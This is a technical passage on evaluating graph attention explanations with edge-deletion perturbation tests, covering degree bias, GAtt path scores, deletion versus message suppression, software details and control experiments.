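Self-loops have attention weights, but they are normally part of the model rather than the data, so most tests leave them in place. The simplest approach is to drop them from the ranking and keep the other weights as they are. Rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 can mislead. If a node's self-loop has weight 0.9 and the edge from its only neighbour has weight 0.1, rescaling raises that edge's weight to 1.0 and moves it to the top of the ranking, even though it originally received little attention.

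Including self-loops among the edges to delete changes the test, because removing one takes away part of a node's access to its own features, which may matter more than any citation. With or without self-loops, researchers should calculate r from only the edges that the test can delete. Otherwise, the same value of r will correspond to different amounts of damage in different papers.

### How a whole-graph ranking becomes a ranking by degree

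The most serious problem arises when weights from different nodes go into one list. Softmax makes the weights at each receiving node sum to 1, so an edge's weight depends on that node's degree, meaning the number of neighbours that send it messages. With uniform attention and no self-loops, an edge into a node with one such neighbour has a weight of 1.0, and an edge into a node with fifty has a weight of 0.02. Sorting all the graph's edges by attention weight then sorts them by the inverse of the receiving node's degree.

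A star-shaped graph shows how this affects the curves. One hub is linked in both directions to 50 outer nodes, which makes 100 directed edges. Each outer node receives one edge of weight 1.0, and the hub receives 50 edges of weight 0.02 each. Suppose a one-layer model labels each node correctly while it has at least one incoming edge, and incorrectly once it has none.

Positive perturbation starts with the edges into the outer nodes and cuts off one node with every deletion. Negative perturbation starts with the edges into the hub, which keeps its label until it loses the last of them. Retention over the 51 nodes is then

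| | r = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive curve | 1 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Negative curve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

The slopes are −1.96 and −0.03. They are further apart than in the earlier invented example of a good ranking (−1.51 and −0.46), even though the attention here is uniform and carries no information about which neighbours matter.

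The test correctly shows that the ranking puts the more important edges first, since an outer node depends on its only edge and the hub can lose most of its edges with little effect. But counting neighbours would have produced the same ranking without any attention weights, so a ranking by inverse degree is a useful control.

Self-loops reduce the problem only slightly. With uniform attention over neighbours and the node itself, the two weights become 1/2 and 1/51, so their ratio falls from 50 to 25.5.

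### Ranking within nodes instead

One way to remove the effect of degree is to rank each node's incoming edges separately and delete the same share at every node, but this works poorly on sparse graphs. Cora has 3.9 incoming edges per node on average, so deleting 10% at each node usually means deleting less than one edge. Nodes with a single neighbour add nothing to the test, because their only edge ranks both highest and lowest.

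Another way is to keep a single list but multiply each weight by the number of neighbours at the receiving node. An edge with an equal share of the attention then scores 1, whatever the node's degree. In the star graph every edge would score 1, and if we broke the ties at random, the two curves would be the same apart from small differences due to chance. Random tie-breaking is necessary because software often stores edges in order of node number, and if the sort kept that order, we would delete all of one node's edges before moving on to the next. The correction has its own bias, though. Edges into hubs tend to fill both ends of the list, because an edge into a fifty-neighbour node can score anything from 0 to 50, while an edge into a one-neighbour node always scores 1.

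A third option is to rank the edges that can affect each target node's prediction separately, and to run the deletions for each target on their own. This is closest to how people use explanations, since they usually want to know why a particular paper got a particular label. It also prevents deletions meant for one node from affecting another node's prediction. But a base set of 5,000 nodes with five removal fractions in each direction would need 50,000 runs of the model. Each run could use just the small part of the graph around the target.

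A single ranking of the whole graph needs only ten such runs and addresses the broader question of which edges the model's predictions depend on overall. It is a reasonable choice if the analysis accounts for node degree.

### How uniform attention is in practice

The degree problem would matter less if trained models gave much more weight to some neighbours than to others, but on citation graphs they often don't. Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2018), in *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks*, found that a GAT's weights on Cora and Citeseer were almost uniform at most nodes, particularly those with few neighbours. Even some nodes with many neighbours had nearly equal weights. They were worried about robustness, because a false node linked to a hundred papers would influence all of them about as much as any genuine neighbour. They added a training penalty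 that pushes attention away from uniform, so the evenness of the weights depends partly on the training method.

More recent measurements agree. Da Costa and Modenesi calculated an effective number of neighbours for each node i,

$$n_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2}$$

If a node spreads its attention evenly over five edges, $n_i$ is 5, and if it puts all its attention on one edge, $n_i$ is 1. The model could learn how sparse its attention should be, but on the citation graphs it stayed at ordinary softmax, so there the figures describe a GATv2. The average $n_i$ was 4.72 on Cora, 3.69 on Citeseer and 5.43 on Pubmed. Perfectly uniform attention would give the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, plus 1 for the self-loop, which is 4.90, 3.74 and 5.50. The averages were therefore 96% to 99% of the maximum.

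This still leaves some differences between neighbours. A node with five weights of 0.26, 0.23, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.14 has an effective number of 4.78, or 96% of 5, though its largest weight is nearly twice its smallest. But weights differ much more between nodes, by a factor of 25 between a node with one neighbour and a node with fifty, so degree would decide most of the order in a ranking of all the graph's edges.

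Attention is sharper on some other data, as Zhang and colleagues found with protein interactions. On Roman-Empire, da Costa and Modenesi's model moved well away from softmax and set about 42% of its weights to zero, leaving an effective number of 1.89. The zeros were informative, because accuracy fell from 72.4% to 59.4% when the researchers instead removed the same share of each neighbourhood at random. Degree cannot explain that gap, since the random version thinned every neighbourhood equally. The result applies to a model that can ignore neighbours completely, which softmax cannot do.

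Some apparent differences in sharpness may be due to degree. Da Costa and Modenesi also report Gini coefficients for first-layer weights, where 0 means all the weights are equal and values near 1 mean a few edges have nearly all the weight. They found 0.34 to 0.40 on Cora, and 0.52 to 0.54 for GAT and GATv2 on Wisconsin, a small graph of university web pages. The calculation appears to pool weights from the whole graph. If so, uniform attention would not give a Gini coefficient of 0 unless every node had the same degree. In the star graph, where attention is uniform at every node, the pooled coefficient is 0.48. The effective number of neighbours avoids this problem because it is first calculated for each node separately.

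### Why the original GAT ranks neighbours the same way everywhere

In the original GAT, even the order of a node's neighbours says little about that node in particular. Brody and colleagues showed why by splitting the learned vector $a$ into two halves, $a_1$ for the receiving node and $a_2$ for the sending node. The attention score is then

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(a_1^{\top} z_i + a_2^{\top} z_j\right)$$

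At a receiving node i, the term $a_1^{\top} z_i$ is the same for all neighbours, so only $a_2^{\top} z_j$ affects their ranking. LeakyReLU and softmax preserve this ranking because a larger input always gives a larger output. If $a_2^{\top} z_j$ is higher for paper A than for paper B, every paper that cites both gives A more weight. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

The receiving node's term affects how even the weights are, but not their order. Suppose three neighbours have sender terms of 1, 0 and −1. If the receiving node's term is 2, their scores are 3, 2 and 1, and their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If it is −2, the sums are −1, −2 and −3. A LeakyReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 turns these into −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, and the weights become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, which are closer together but in the same order.

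GATv2 moves the nonlinear step so that it comes between the two learned operations:

$$e_{ij} = a^{\top}\,\text{LeakyReLU}\left(W[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\right)$$

The score no longer splits into a receiver term and a sender term. For example, let each node's vector be a single number, either +1 or −1. If $W$ produces $h_i + h_j$ and $-(h_i + h_j)$, and $a$ adds them after LeakyReLU, the score is $0.8\,|h_i + h_j|$, which is 1.6 if the two nodes match and 0 if they don't. A +1 node therefore gives more weight to +1 neighbours and a −1 node to −1 neighbours, which no single head of the original GAT can do.

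Brody and colleagues tested the difference on an artificial lookup task. Each graph had a set of key nodes, each with a letter and a number, and a set of query nodes with only a letter. The model had to give every query node the number belonging to its letter, so each query had to attend to a different key. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training data, and one with eight heads fitted it but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 with one head was always right, even with 100 keys.

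Static attention limits what a model can compute, but it doesn't make the weights unfaithful. If a GAT uses the same neighbours everywhere, a ranking that reflects this is correct. Static attention also limits what the explanation can show, because a high weight in one head may mean only that the sending node scores highly throughout the graph. Brody and colleagues' proof covers each head separately, so an average over several heads can rank neighbours differently at different nodes. This could happen merely because some heads concentrate their weight more at one node than at another.

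### Following weights along paths with GAtt

Plain averaging treats an edge's first-layer and last-layer weights as interchangeable, although their messages take different routes to the prediction. Shin and colleagues designed GAtt to follow these routes using the computation tree described earlier, which has the target node at its root and one level below it for each layer. The same edge can appear in several places in this tree.

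For each appearance of an edge, GAtt takes the edge's weight and multiplies it by every weight that lies between that point and the root. It then adds up the results. Let $A^{(m)}$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer m, with $\alpha_{ij}^{(m)}$ in row i and column j. The score of the edge from j to i, for target node v, is

$$\phi_{ij}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L}\left[A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(m+1)}\right]_{vi}\alpha_{ij}^{(m)}$$

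The term in square brackets is the combined weight of all paths from node i to the target through the remaining layers. For the last layer, no layers remain, so the term is 1 if i is the target and 0 otherwise.

Shin and colleagues illustrate the formula on the Infection benchmark, an artificial graph in which a node's label depends on its distance from the nearest infected node. In a two-layer GAT, the edge from node 40 to the target, node 27, has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The second-layer message goes straight into the target's output, so it counts as 0.25. The first-layer message has to pass through node 27's self-loop, which also has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer. The score is therefore

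$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475$$

The plain average of the two weights is 0.575. An edge two steps from the target with the same pair of weights would have the same average, although its second-layer weight has no effect on this target. GAtt would ignore that second-layer weight and multiply the first-layer weight by the weight of the edge that carries the message onward. If that onward edge had a weight of 0.25, the score would be 0.225.

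GAtt needs no training, and the matrix form makes it fairly quick. Shin and colleagues scored edges for 10,000 target nodes in Arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, in about 15 minutes. But the formula doesn't account for what the messages contain, so it can't correct for a small weight on a large message or show whether an edge supports or opposes a prediction.

GAtt ranks edges separately for each target node, so a test on the whole graph requires combining the scores. For graph classification, Shin and colleagues sum each edge's scores over all target nodes, to match a readout that sums the nodes' vectors. Summing over the base set would suit node classification, because retention also counts predictions across many nodes. In the star graph with a two-layer model and uniform attention, this sum gives every edge a score of 1.02. An edge into the hub has little effect on the hub, but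 the sum also includes its effect on the 50 outer nodes beyond the hub.

Summing does not always remove the effect of degree. Under the same assumptions, an edge between two nodes that have only each other as neighbours would score 2, while an edge in a region where every node has 50 neighbours would score 0.04.

### How well GAtt predicts the model's behaviour

To test GAtt, Shin and colleagues picked 100 target nodes at random in each dataset and scored every edge that could affect them. They then weakened one edge at a time, by setting its attention score to zero before the softmax, and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original prediction fell. A faithful score should be high for the edges that cause large drops. They also checked whether the score could pick out the edges that changed the predicted label, using a measure (AUROC) that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect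 ranking. For two-layer models on Cora, the results were

| Model and measure | GAtt | Plain average | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, correlation with drop in confidence | 0.85 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| GAT, AUROC for changed labels | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| GATv2, correlation with drop in confidence | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GATv2, AUROC for changed labels | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two GAT correlations come from the same model and attention weights. A researcher who used the plain average might conclude that attention explained this model poorly, even though much of the low correlation came from averaging. GAtt also had higher correlations than the plain average for two-layer GATs on all seven real datasets, at 0.69 to 0.88 compared with 0.08 to 0.37.

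It is less clear how much of GAtt's success comes from what the attention learned. If attention is uniform, every number in the formula depends only on how many neighbours the nodes have, so one could calculate the scores without training a model. Attention on Cora is usually close to uniform, so GAtt's scores there are probably close to these structural scores. The correlation of 0.85 may mostly reflect how near each edge is to the target and how many other edges it shares attention with. Shin and colleagues compared GAtt with averaged attention and random scores, but did not test uniform weights in the same formula, which would have separated the effect of learned attention from that of graph structure.

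Their tests of two simplified versions of GAtt support the same conclusion. The first adds up an edge's weights over all its appearances in the tree, without multiplying them along the path. Its correlation on Cora with a two-layer model was 0.77. The second multiplies along the path but averages over appearances instead of adding, and it reached 0.81. Both versions therefore recover most of the improvement over plain averaging with two layers. With three layers on Cora, they fell to 0.64 and 0.69, while GAtt stayed at 0.86.

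The correlations in the table also depend on the size of the scores, but a perturbation test uses only their order. On Cora the order was fairly reliable, with rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.71 on two standard measures. On Arxiv, GAtt's ordinary correlation was 0.78, but its rank correlations were only 0.20 and 0.26. A few edges with high scores and large effects can produce this combination even if the other edges are ordered unreliably. Such a ranking could still give a steep positive curve, since the important edges come first, but it would be a poor guide to which edges negative perturbation can safely remove.

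GAtt does worse on GATv2 than on the original GAT. Its correlations for two-layer GATv2 models were between 0.05 and 0.27 on the seven datasets, and on Pubmed the rank correlations were slightly negative. Two versions of another attention model, SuperGAT, scored only 0.13 and 0.17 on Cora. Shin and colleagues suggest that the original GAT does better because its static attention makes the weights more predictable, but they did not test this. If they are right, GATv2's weights are harder to use as an explanation because of the same design that makes the model more capable.

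The high AUROC values for GATv2 are only partly reassuring. Few edges change a label when weakened, and a score can get a high AUROC just by ranking those few near the top. On Pubmed, random scores had an AUROC of 0.13 for the two-layer GATv2 instead of the expected 0.5, which is unlikely unless very few labels changed.

The Infection benchmark offers better evidence that GATv2's weights contain useful information. The known correct explanation is the path from the nearest infected node to the target. For a three-layer GATv2 that classified 99.9% of test nodes correctly, plain averaging of the attention weights identified the edges on this path with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. GAtt reached 0.86 with the same weights.

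## What deleting an edge does to the model

Deleting the top edge of the five-edge node made its other four attention weights grow, because softmax divided the deleted edge's 0.40 among them. A researcher can prevent this growth by setting the edge's message to zero and leaving the other weights unchanged. Another option is to keep the edge and lower its attention score. Papers describe all three operations as removing or masking an edge, but the operations can produce different curves for the same model and ranking.

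### Structural deletion and message suppression

Structural deletion removes an edge from the graph and reruns the model, so everything that depends on the graph changes, including the other attention weights at the receiving node. Message suppression multiplies the edge's message by zero but leaves the graph unchanged, so the edge keeps its share of the attention.

The difference appears when the five-edge node also has a skip connection that contributes +0.15. The node's attention weights are still 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and its messages are +1, +0.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. A positive output still means class A.

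| | Weighted sum | With skip term | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact graph | 0.275 | 0.425 | A |
| Top edge suppressed | −0.125 | 0.025 | A |
| Top edge deleted | −0.208 | −0.058 | B |

Suppressing the edge leaves the other weights unchanged, while deleting it divides them by 0.60, which makes the negative sum large enough to outweigh the skip term. The node therefore counts as retained under suppression but lost under deletion.

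Without the skip term, the predictions would agree, because dividing the sum by a positive number can't change its sign. They can differ only if the model adds something outside the softmax or processes the result further, as nearly all models do. Using several heads can make them differ, because deletion rescales each head by a different amount. Adding a constant after the weighted sum can too.

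A little algebra shows what each intervention measures. Let $y$ be the node's weighted sum before any skip term, and let $\alpha$ and $m$ be the weight and message of one edge. The output falls by

$$\text{suppression: } \alpha m \qquad\qquad \text{deletion: } \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(m - y)$$

The effect of deleting an edge depends on how far its message is from the node's average, whereas the effect of suppressing it depends on the size of the message. Deleting an edge whose message equals the average therefore does nothing, however large the edge's weight.

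Suppose all five neighbours send +1 and the skip term is −0.5. The output is 0.5, and deleting any four of the edges leaves it at 0.5. But suppressing the two edges with the highest attention weights lowers the output to 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, which flips the prediction. Suppressing the other three lowers it only to 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15, so the prediction stays the same. The attention weights would therefore pass a suppression test at this node, but a deletion test would show no difference between edges with high and low weights.

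Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Deletion shows what the model would have predicted if a citation had not existed. Here the prediction would have been the same, because the neighbours are interchangeable. Suppression shows how much the output depended on what arrived along an edge, given how the model had divided its attention. People who explain a paper's predicted topic by pointing to one of its citations usually seem to mean something closer to what deletion measures, since they would expect the prediction to be less secure without that citation.

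In models with several layers, suppression usually holds the attention weights fixed only in the first layer. Silencing a message in that layer changes the receiving node's vector, and the second layer computes its attention scores from the changed vectors. To hold every weight fixed, a researcher would have to save the weights from the intact run and reuse them.

### Setting an attention score to zero

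When Shin and colleagues tested GAtt, their way of combining attention weights along paths, they set attention scores to zero before the softmax. They avoided deleting edges because that can produce graphs unlike those the model was trained on. They avoided setting weights to zero after the softmax because the remaining weights would no longer add up to 1, which never happens when the model runs normally.

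This keeps the weights properly normalized, but a score of zero has no special meaning in a softmax. It lowers an edge's weight only if the score was positive to begin with. Take three edges with scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, and treat each edge alone:

| Original score | Original weight | Weight after setting the score to zero | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.61 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
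| −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.17 | +0.06 |

The first edge loses about half its weight, and the third edge's weight increases by half. Anyone who treats both as weakened edges in a test will misinterpret the third.

We can't predict from the attention weights alone which of these will happen, because adding the same number to every score at a node leaves the weights unchanged. The five-edge node's weights could come from scores of 2.08, 1.61, 1.39, 0.70 and 0.00, or from the same scores each lowered by 3. Setting the top score to zero would cut that edge's weight from 0.40 to 0.08 in the first case and raise it to 0.63 in the second.

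GAtt's correlation of 0.85 on Cora therefore measures how well its scores predict the effect of this particular change, not the effect of removing edges. Some of the edges may have gained weight. The comparison with plain averaging is still fair, since both methods were tested on the same changes in the same model.

Setting scores to zero also works badly for a full perturbation curve. At r = 1, every score would be zero, so each node would still receive all its neighbours' messages and weight them equally. On Cora, where a trained GAT's attention is already close to uniform, this might change few predictions. The curve would therefore test whether the model depends on uneven attention, rather than whether it needs the edges.

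Setting an edge's score to minus infinity removes the edge. The exponential of the score is zero, so the edge's weight becomes zero and the other weights grow so that they still sum to one. In an ordinary GAT, the graph affects the output only by deciding which edges enter each softmax, so masking an edge this way in every layer and head is the same as structural deletion. In a graph transformer that also uses the graph to compute distances or position features, masking differs from structural deletion unless the researcher recomputes those as well.

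### What common software does

A researcher may choose between structural deletion and message suppression without noticing. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for graph models, the GAT layer runs the softmax over whichever edges it receives and then multiplies each message by its weight (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gat_conv*). Leaving an edge out of the input is therefore structural deletion. The library's edge masks instead multiply the finished message, after the softmax (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*), so a mask value of zero is message suppression.

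The library also has a function that computes the two fidelity scores. The documentation in *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* describes Fid+ as removing the explanation from the graph. But the function it calls, in Debian's copy of *explainer.py*, gives the model the full list of edges and applies masks, so the scores measure suppression. Two people using the same library, model and ranking could both report that they removed the top 10% of edges, yet get different numbers if one deleted the edges and the other masked them.

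This function also doesn't fully remove edges if the mask holds raw attention weights. It multiplies messages by the mask for Fid− and by one minus the mask for Fid+, so an edge with a weight of 0.40 keeps 40% of its message for Fid− and 60% for Fid+. The researcher has to turn the weights into zeros and ones first, for instance by setting the top 10% to one and the rest to zero.

Structural deletion and suppression both keep self-loops. By default the GAT layer discards any self-loops in the input and adds its own, and the masking code gives these a value of 1. The two methods still have different effects once a node has lost all its neighbours. With four neighbours and uniform attention, the self-loop has a weight of 0.2. Deleting the four edges structurally raises this to 1, so the node's own message arrives at full strength. Suppressing them leaves it at 0.2, and the constant that the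 layer adds by default may then determine the prediction.

Hu and colleagues define their curves with a mask over the edges and describe the procedure as removing edges, wording that fits either intervention. Anyone reproducing their curves should check the code or run the test both ways.

### When the two interventions agree

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, give two conditions under which the choice makes no difference. First, adding a message of zero must not change the result when a node combines its messages. A sum meets this condition but an average does not, since the average of 6 and 6 is 6, while the average of 6, 6 and 0 is 4. Second, the weight on each remaining edge must not depend on which other edges exist.

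If every layer meets both conditions, and any readout uses only the final node vectors, deletion and suppression give identical outputs for any graph, parameter setting and set of removed edges. Both runs start from the same node features, so the surviving messages are the same. Their weights are also the same, and the suppressed messages add nothing, so both runs pass the same vectors to the next layer. The same argument then applies to each later layer.

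The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which simply adds up messages with a weight of 1, meets both conditions. A GCN fails the second because its weights depend on the number of neighbours. Attention fails it because every edge at a node shares one softmax. For models that sum their weighted messages, Di Mauro and colleagues show that the first-layer difference between the two interventions at node v is

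$$\Delta_v = \sum_{\text{surviving edges}} (\text{new weight} - \text{old weight}) \times \text{message}$$

The removed edge does not appear in this formula because it contributes nothing under either intervention. In the five-edge node, deleting the top edge raises the other weights by 0.167, 0.133, 0.067 and 0.033. Multiplying each increase by its edge's message and summing the results gives −0.083, which is the change from −0.125 to −0.208.

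With softmax attention, deleting an edge divides each remaining weight by the sum of the remaining weights. This multiplies them by 1.67 if the deleted edge had weight 0.40, but by only 1.05 if it had weight 0.05. The choice of intervention therefore tends to affect the positive curve more than the negative one, although the extra contributions can cancel. Di Mauro and colleagues point out, for example, that raising the weights on messages of +1 and −1 by the same amount leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

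They also checked untrained models on a small irregular graph, trying every possible set of removed edges. The largest difference in logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) between deletion and suppression was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. GraphSAGE, another graph model, gave 0 when it summed messages and 0.410 when it averaged them. These results confirm that the two interventions can give different outputs, but they are limited evidence about trained models.

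### Rankings built and tested with different interventions

Explanation methods often perturb the model to rank edges, so the choice between deletion and suppression can arise in the explanation as well as in the test. Di Mauro and colleagues studied this with integrated gradients, which gives each edge a gate, opens the gates gradually from 0 to 1, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each gate along the way. The ranking is based on deletion if the gate is placed before the softmax or before a GCN counts neighbours, and on suppression if it is placed on the finished message.

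They then tested both rankings with both interventions. In each test they removed the top-ranked edges in steps of 10%, up to 50%, and measured the area under the curve of how far the predicted class's logit fell. A larger area means that removing the top edges did more damage. If F has the ranking's basis as its first letter and the test as its second, with S for structural deletion and M for message suppression, then

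$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

$C_S$ is the advantage of the deletion-based ranking in the deletion test, and $C_M$ is the advantage of the suppression-based ranking in the suppression test. A positive D, called an interaction, means that the rankings' relative performance depends on the test. If both advantages are positive, each ranking does better than the other in the test that matches it.

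The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real, and 22 combinations of dataset and model type. For each combination the researchers trained 40 models, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and tested each model on up to 50 graphs. The nine GIN combinations served as controls, and in them the two interventions agreed to within 0.00001, as the theory requires. The GCN and GATv2 classifiers on one dataset, Tox21, performed too poorly to be worth explaining, which left eight GCN and three GATv2 combinations.

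D was positive in 10 of these 11, and in each of the ten it was positive for all ten seeds. Each ranking won its own test in nine. The table shows the three GATv2 results and the two GCN exceptions:

| Model and dataset | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATv2, MUTAG | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 |
| GATv2, Mutagenicity | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| GATv2, BACE | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| GCN, Synth-Dist | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
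| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

On Synth-Dist, where the label depends on the distance between two planted shapes, the suppression-based ranking did better on both tests. On BA-2Motifs, D was positive for two-layer models and negative for deeper ones. The confidence interval for its average included zero.

Di Mauro and colleagues also report D for the predicted class's probability, which is easier to interpret than its logit. The test covers half the range of r and D adds up two comparisons, so this D equals the average advantage of the matching ranking. For GATv2, it was 6 percentage points on MUTAG, 8 on Mutagenicity and 15 on BACE. These differences are large enough to change which of two explanation methods looks better.

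The choice of output measure barely changed the number of positive results, but it did change which combinations were positive. With probability instead of the logit, the positive results included BA-2Motifs but no longer included SPMotif, another synthetic dataset.

The results are at most suggestive about attention. Only three combinations used an attention model, and all three involved molecules. The experiment ranked edges by integrated gradients rather than by attention weights, which come from the intact model and have no matching intervention. It also removed only top-ranked edges, so it has no negative curves, and it tested graph classification but not node classification.

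A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to the attention test, because it kept one ranking, from GNNExplainer, and changed only the intervention. The two interventions gave clearly different areas in seven of the 11 combinations, with suppression doing more damage in five and deletion in two. For GATv2, though, the differences in probability were small, averaging about 0 percentage points on MUTAG, 2 on Mutagenicity and 3 on BACE. If attention rankings behave similarly, the choice of intervention might shift a curve slightly without reversing the conclusion. But nodes in molecules have few neighbours, so the result may not carry over to citation or product graphs.

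The crossed test was less reliable with GNNExplainer. The test used one ranking built for each intervention, and both rankings won under their own interventions in only four of the 11 combinations. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave a substantially different ranking. Di Mauro and colleagues call this part exploratory and do not name either intervention as the correct one.

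### Removing one direction or both

A GAT treats an undirected link as two directed edges, often called arcs, and gives each its own attention weight. A researcher can rank and remove arcs separately, or treat the link as one unit and remove both arcs together. Removing only one arc stops a node from receiving its neighbour's message, but the neighbour still receives the node's.

The star graph from the discussion of rankings shows how much this can matter. Each of its 50 links has an arc of weight 1.0 into an outer node and an arc of weight 0.02 into the hub. Ranking the arcs separately gave slopes of −1.96 and −0.03, which looked excellent even though the attention was uniform. If we instead score each link by the sum of its two weights, all 50 tie at 1.02. With random tie-breaking, both curves then fall from 1 to 0.51 at r = 0.5, a slope of about −0.98, so the difference between them disappears.

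Adding the scores for an edge's two directions doesn't always remove the effect of degree, because a link between two nodes with few neighbours still scores higher than one between two hubs. Summing is justified for integrated gradients because the summed scores still add up to the total change in output. Attention weights don't have this property, so a researcher could equally well take the larger of the two.

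Di Mauro and colleagues repeated their main experiment, removing whole links. D became positive in all 11 combinations, and each ranking did best on its own test in all 11. On BA-2Motifs, D rose from −0.263 to 0.332, with a confidence interval now well above zero. The models were the same, so changing only the unit of removal changed the conclusion for that dataset.

Removing a whole link, meaning the arcs in both directions, suits claims about the data. In a molecule, for example, removing only one arc would leave half a bond, which has no chemical meaning. For claims about the computation, it is better to remove arcs separately, because the model weights the two directions separately and may use only one. A single arc may also be the fact of interest in a graph where direction has a meaning, such as who cites whom. But many citation experiments discard direction before training, and in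 those, removing a whole link is closer to removing a citation.

### What to report

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting the intervention, the output measure, the class whose score is measured, and whether the unit is an arc or a link. They also recommend testing both interventions when the question does not settle which one to use. For attention, a description needs two more details: whether the model recomputed the other weights in every layer, and what happened to self-loops. A sufficient description might read:

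We removed both directions of each selected edge from the input graph, kept self-loops, and recomputed attention in every layer. We then counted the nodes that kept their original predicted label.

Running the suppression version as well takes ten more passes through the model for a single ranking of the whole graph. Running both versions on a small GIN first is also worthwhile, because they should agree there to within rounding error, and any larger difference points to a bug.

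## Controls for the curves, and what published results show

As the star graph showed, a wide gap between the two curves doesn't prove that the attention weights pick out the right neighbours. Controls repeat the test with a different ranking or a different model to check whether the gap has a simpler cause.

### Five controls

Deleting edges in random order is the easiest control to run. The researcher shuffles the edges, deletes them at the same removal fractions, and averages the results over perhaps 20 shuffles. The same random curve serves as the baseline for both the positive and negative curves, because a shuffled order doesn't rank the edges. If the positive curve is steeper than the random curve, the difference can't be explained by general fragility, because a fragile model would lose just as many predictions when random edges were deleted.

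The random curve also splits the gap between the positive and negative curves into two parts. In the earlier invented example, deleting a fifth of the edges left retention at 0.5 in the positive run and 0.9 in the negative run. If deleting a random fifth leaves 0.85, most of the gap comes from high-weight edges that matter more than average. If it leaves 0.55, losing high-weight edges is barely worse than losing random ones, and the ranking has mainly found edges the model can do without.

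Random order is too weak a control for a ranking of the whole graph. Deleting a random half of the star graph's edges leaves retention at about 0.51, whereas ranking by the uniform weights gave 0.02 and 0.98. The uniform weights do better than random order only because they reflect node degree.

Inverse-degree order serves as a control because it is the ranking that perfectly uniform attention would produce. If the attention curves match the inverse-degree curves, learning the weights has added nothing to the ranking.

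A stricter control is to shuffle the attention weights among each node's incoming edges, then sort the whole list as before. If the test deletes the two directions of a link separately, each node loses as many edges at each value of r as it did with the real weights, and only the choice of neighbours differs. At the five-edge node, deleting the top edge flips the prediction, but a shuffled order would delete that edge first only one time in five. A clear difference between the real and shuffled curves is therefore evidence that attention identifies particular neighbours. The random pruning in da Costa and Modenesi's experiment was a version of this control at a single level of deletion.

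To show how well a ranking could do on this model, the researcher deletes each edge alone, records how far the model's confidence in its original prediction falls, and ranks the edges by the size of the fall. At the five-edge node, deleting the edge with the highest attention weight lowers the output by 0.48, and deleting the second-highest lowers it by 0.08. Deleting each of the other three, from highest weight to lowest, raises it by 0.19, 0.14 and 0.07. The measured ranking matches the attention ranking on the top two edges and reverses the bottom three.

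If the measured ranking also produces two flat curves, flat attention curves aren't evidence that the attention weights are at fault. The measured ranking isn't a strict upper limit, since it can miss edges that matter only in combination. It also takes a lot of computation, requiring 119,043 separate deletions on Amazon-Photo. In a one-layer model, though, each edge affects only the node it leads to, so a single run can test one incoming edge at every node.

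The last control is an untrained model with random parameters. A GAT layer multiplies each message by its attention weight, so deleting an edge with a large weight tends to change the output more than deleting one with a small weight, whatever the model has learned. The factor $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ in the earlier formula for structural deletion is 0.67 for a weight of 0.40 and 0.053 for a weight of 0.05, a ratio of nearly 13. An untrained model with uneven attention weights may therefore pass the test. Its attention weights would show fairly well which edges affect its output, but a similar gap between the trained model's curves would not be evidence that training had taught attention to find useful neighbours.

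An untrained model's accuracy is close to chance, so this control should count unchanged predictions instead of correct labels. A useful variation is to keep the trained model but rank its edges by the untrained model's attention. If the curves look the same as when edges are ranked by the trained model's attention, training contributes little to the ranking.

### Uncertainty from several training seeds

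Training starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data give different models whose attention weights may disagree. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues found that graph models with built-in explanations gave inconsistent explanations when trained from different random seeds. They traced this to redundancy, which arises when training does too little to keep explanations concise, and found that a simple ensemble of models reduced its effects.

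A researcher can estimate the uncertainty by training five or ten models, running the whole test on each, and comparing the attention curves with the control curves within each model before averaging. Suppose the average gap between the real and neighbourhood-shuffled curves is 0.42, 0.35, 0.40, 0.18 and 0.30 for five seeds. The mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.096. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 0.043. Multiplying that by 2.78, the usual factor for a 95% interval from five values, gives a range of about 0.21 to 0.45.

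The sample size here is five trained models. The 5,000 nodes in a base set share one graph and one trained model, so treating them as independent would make the interval far too narrow. Repeating the control's shuffles makes each model's control curve more precise but doesn't increase the sample size.

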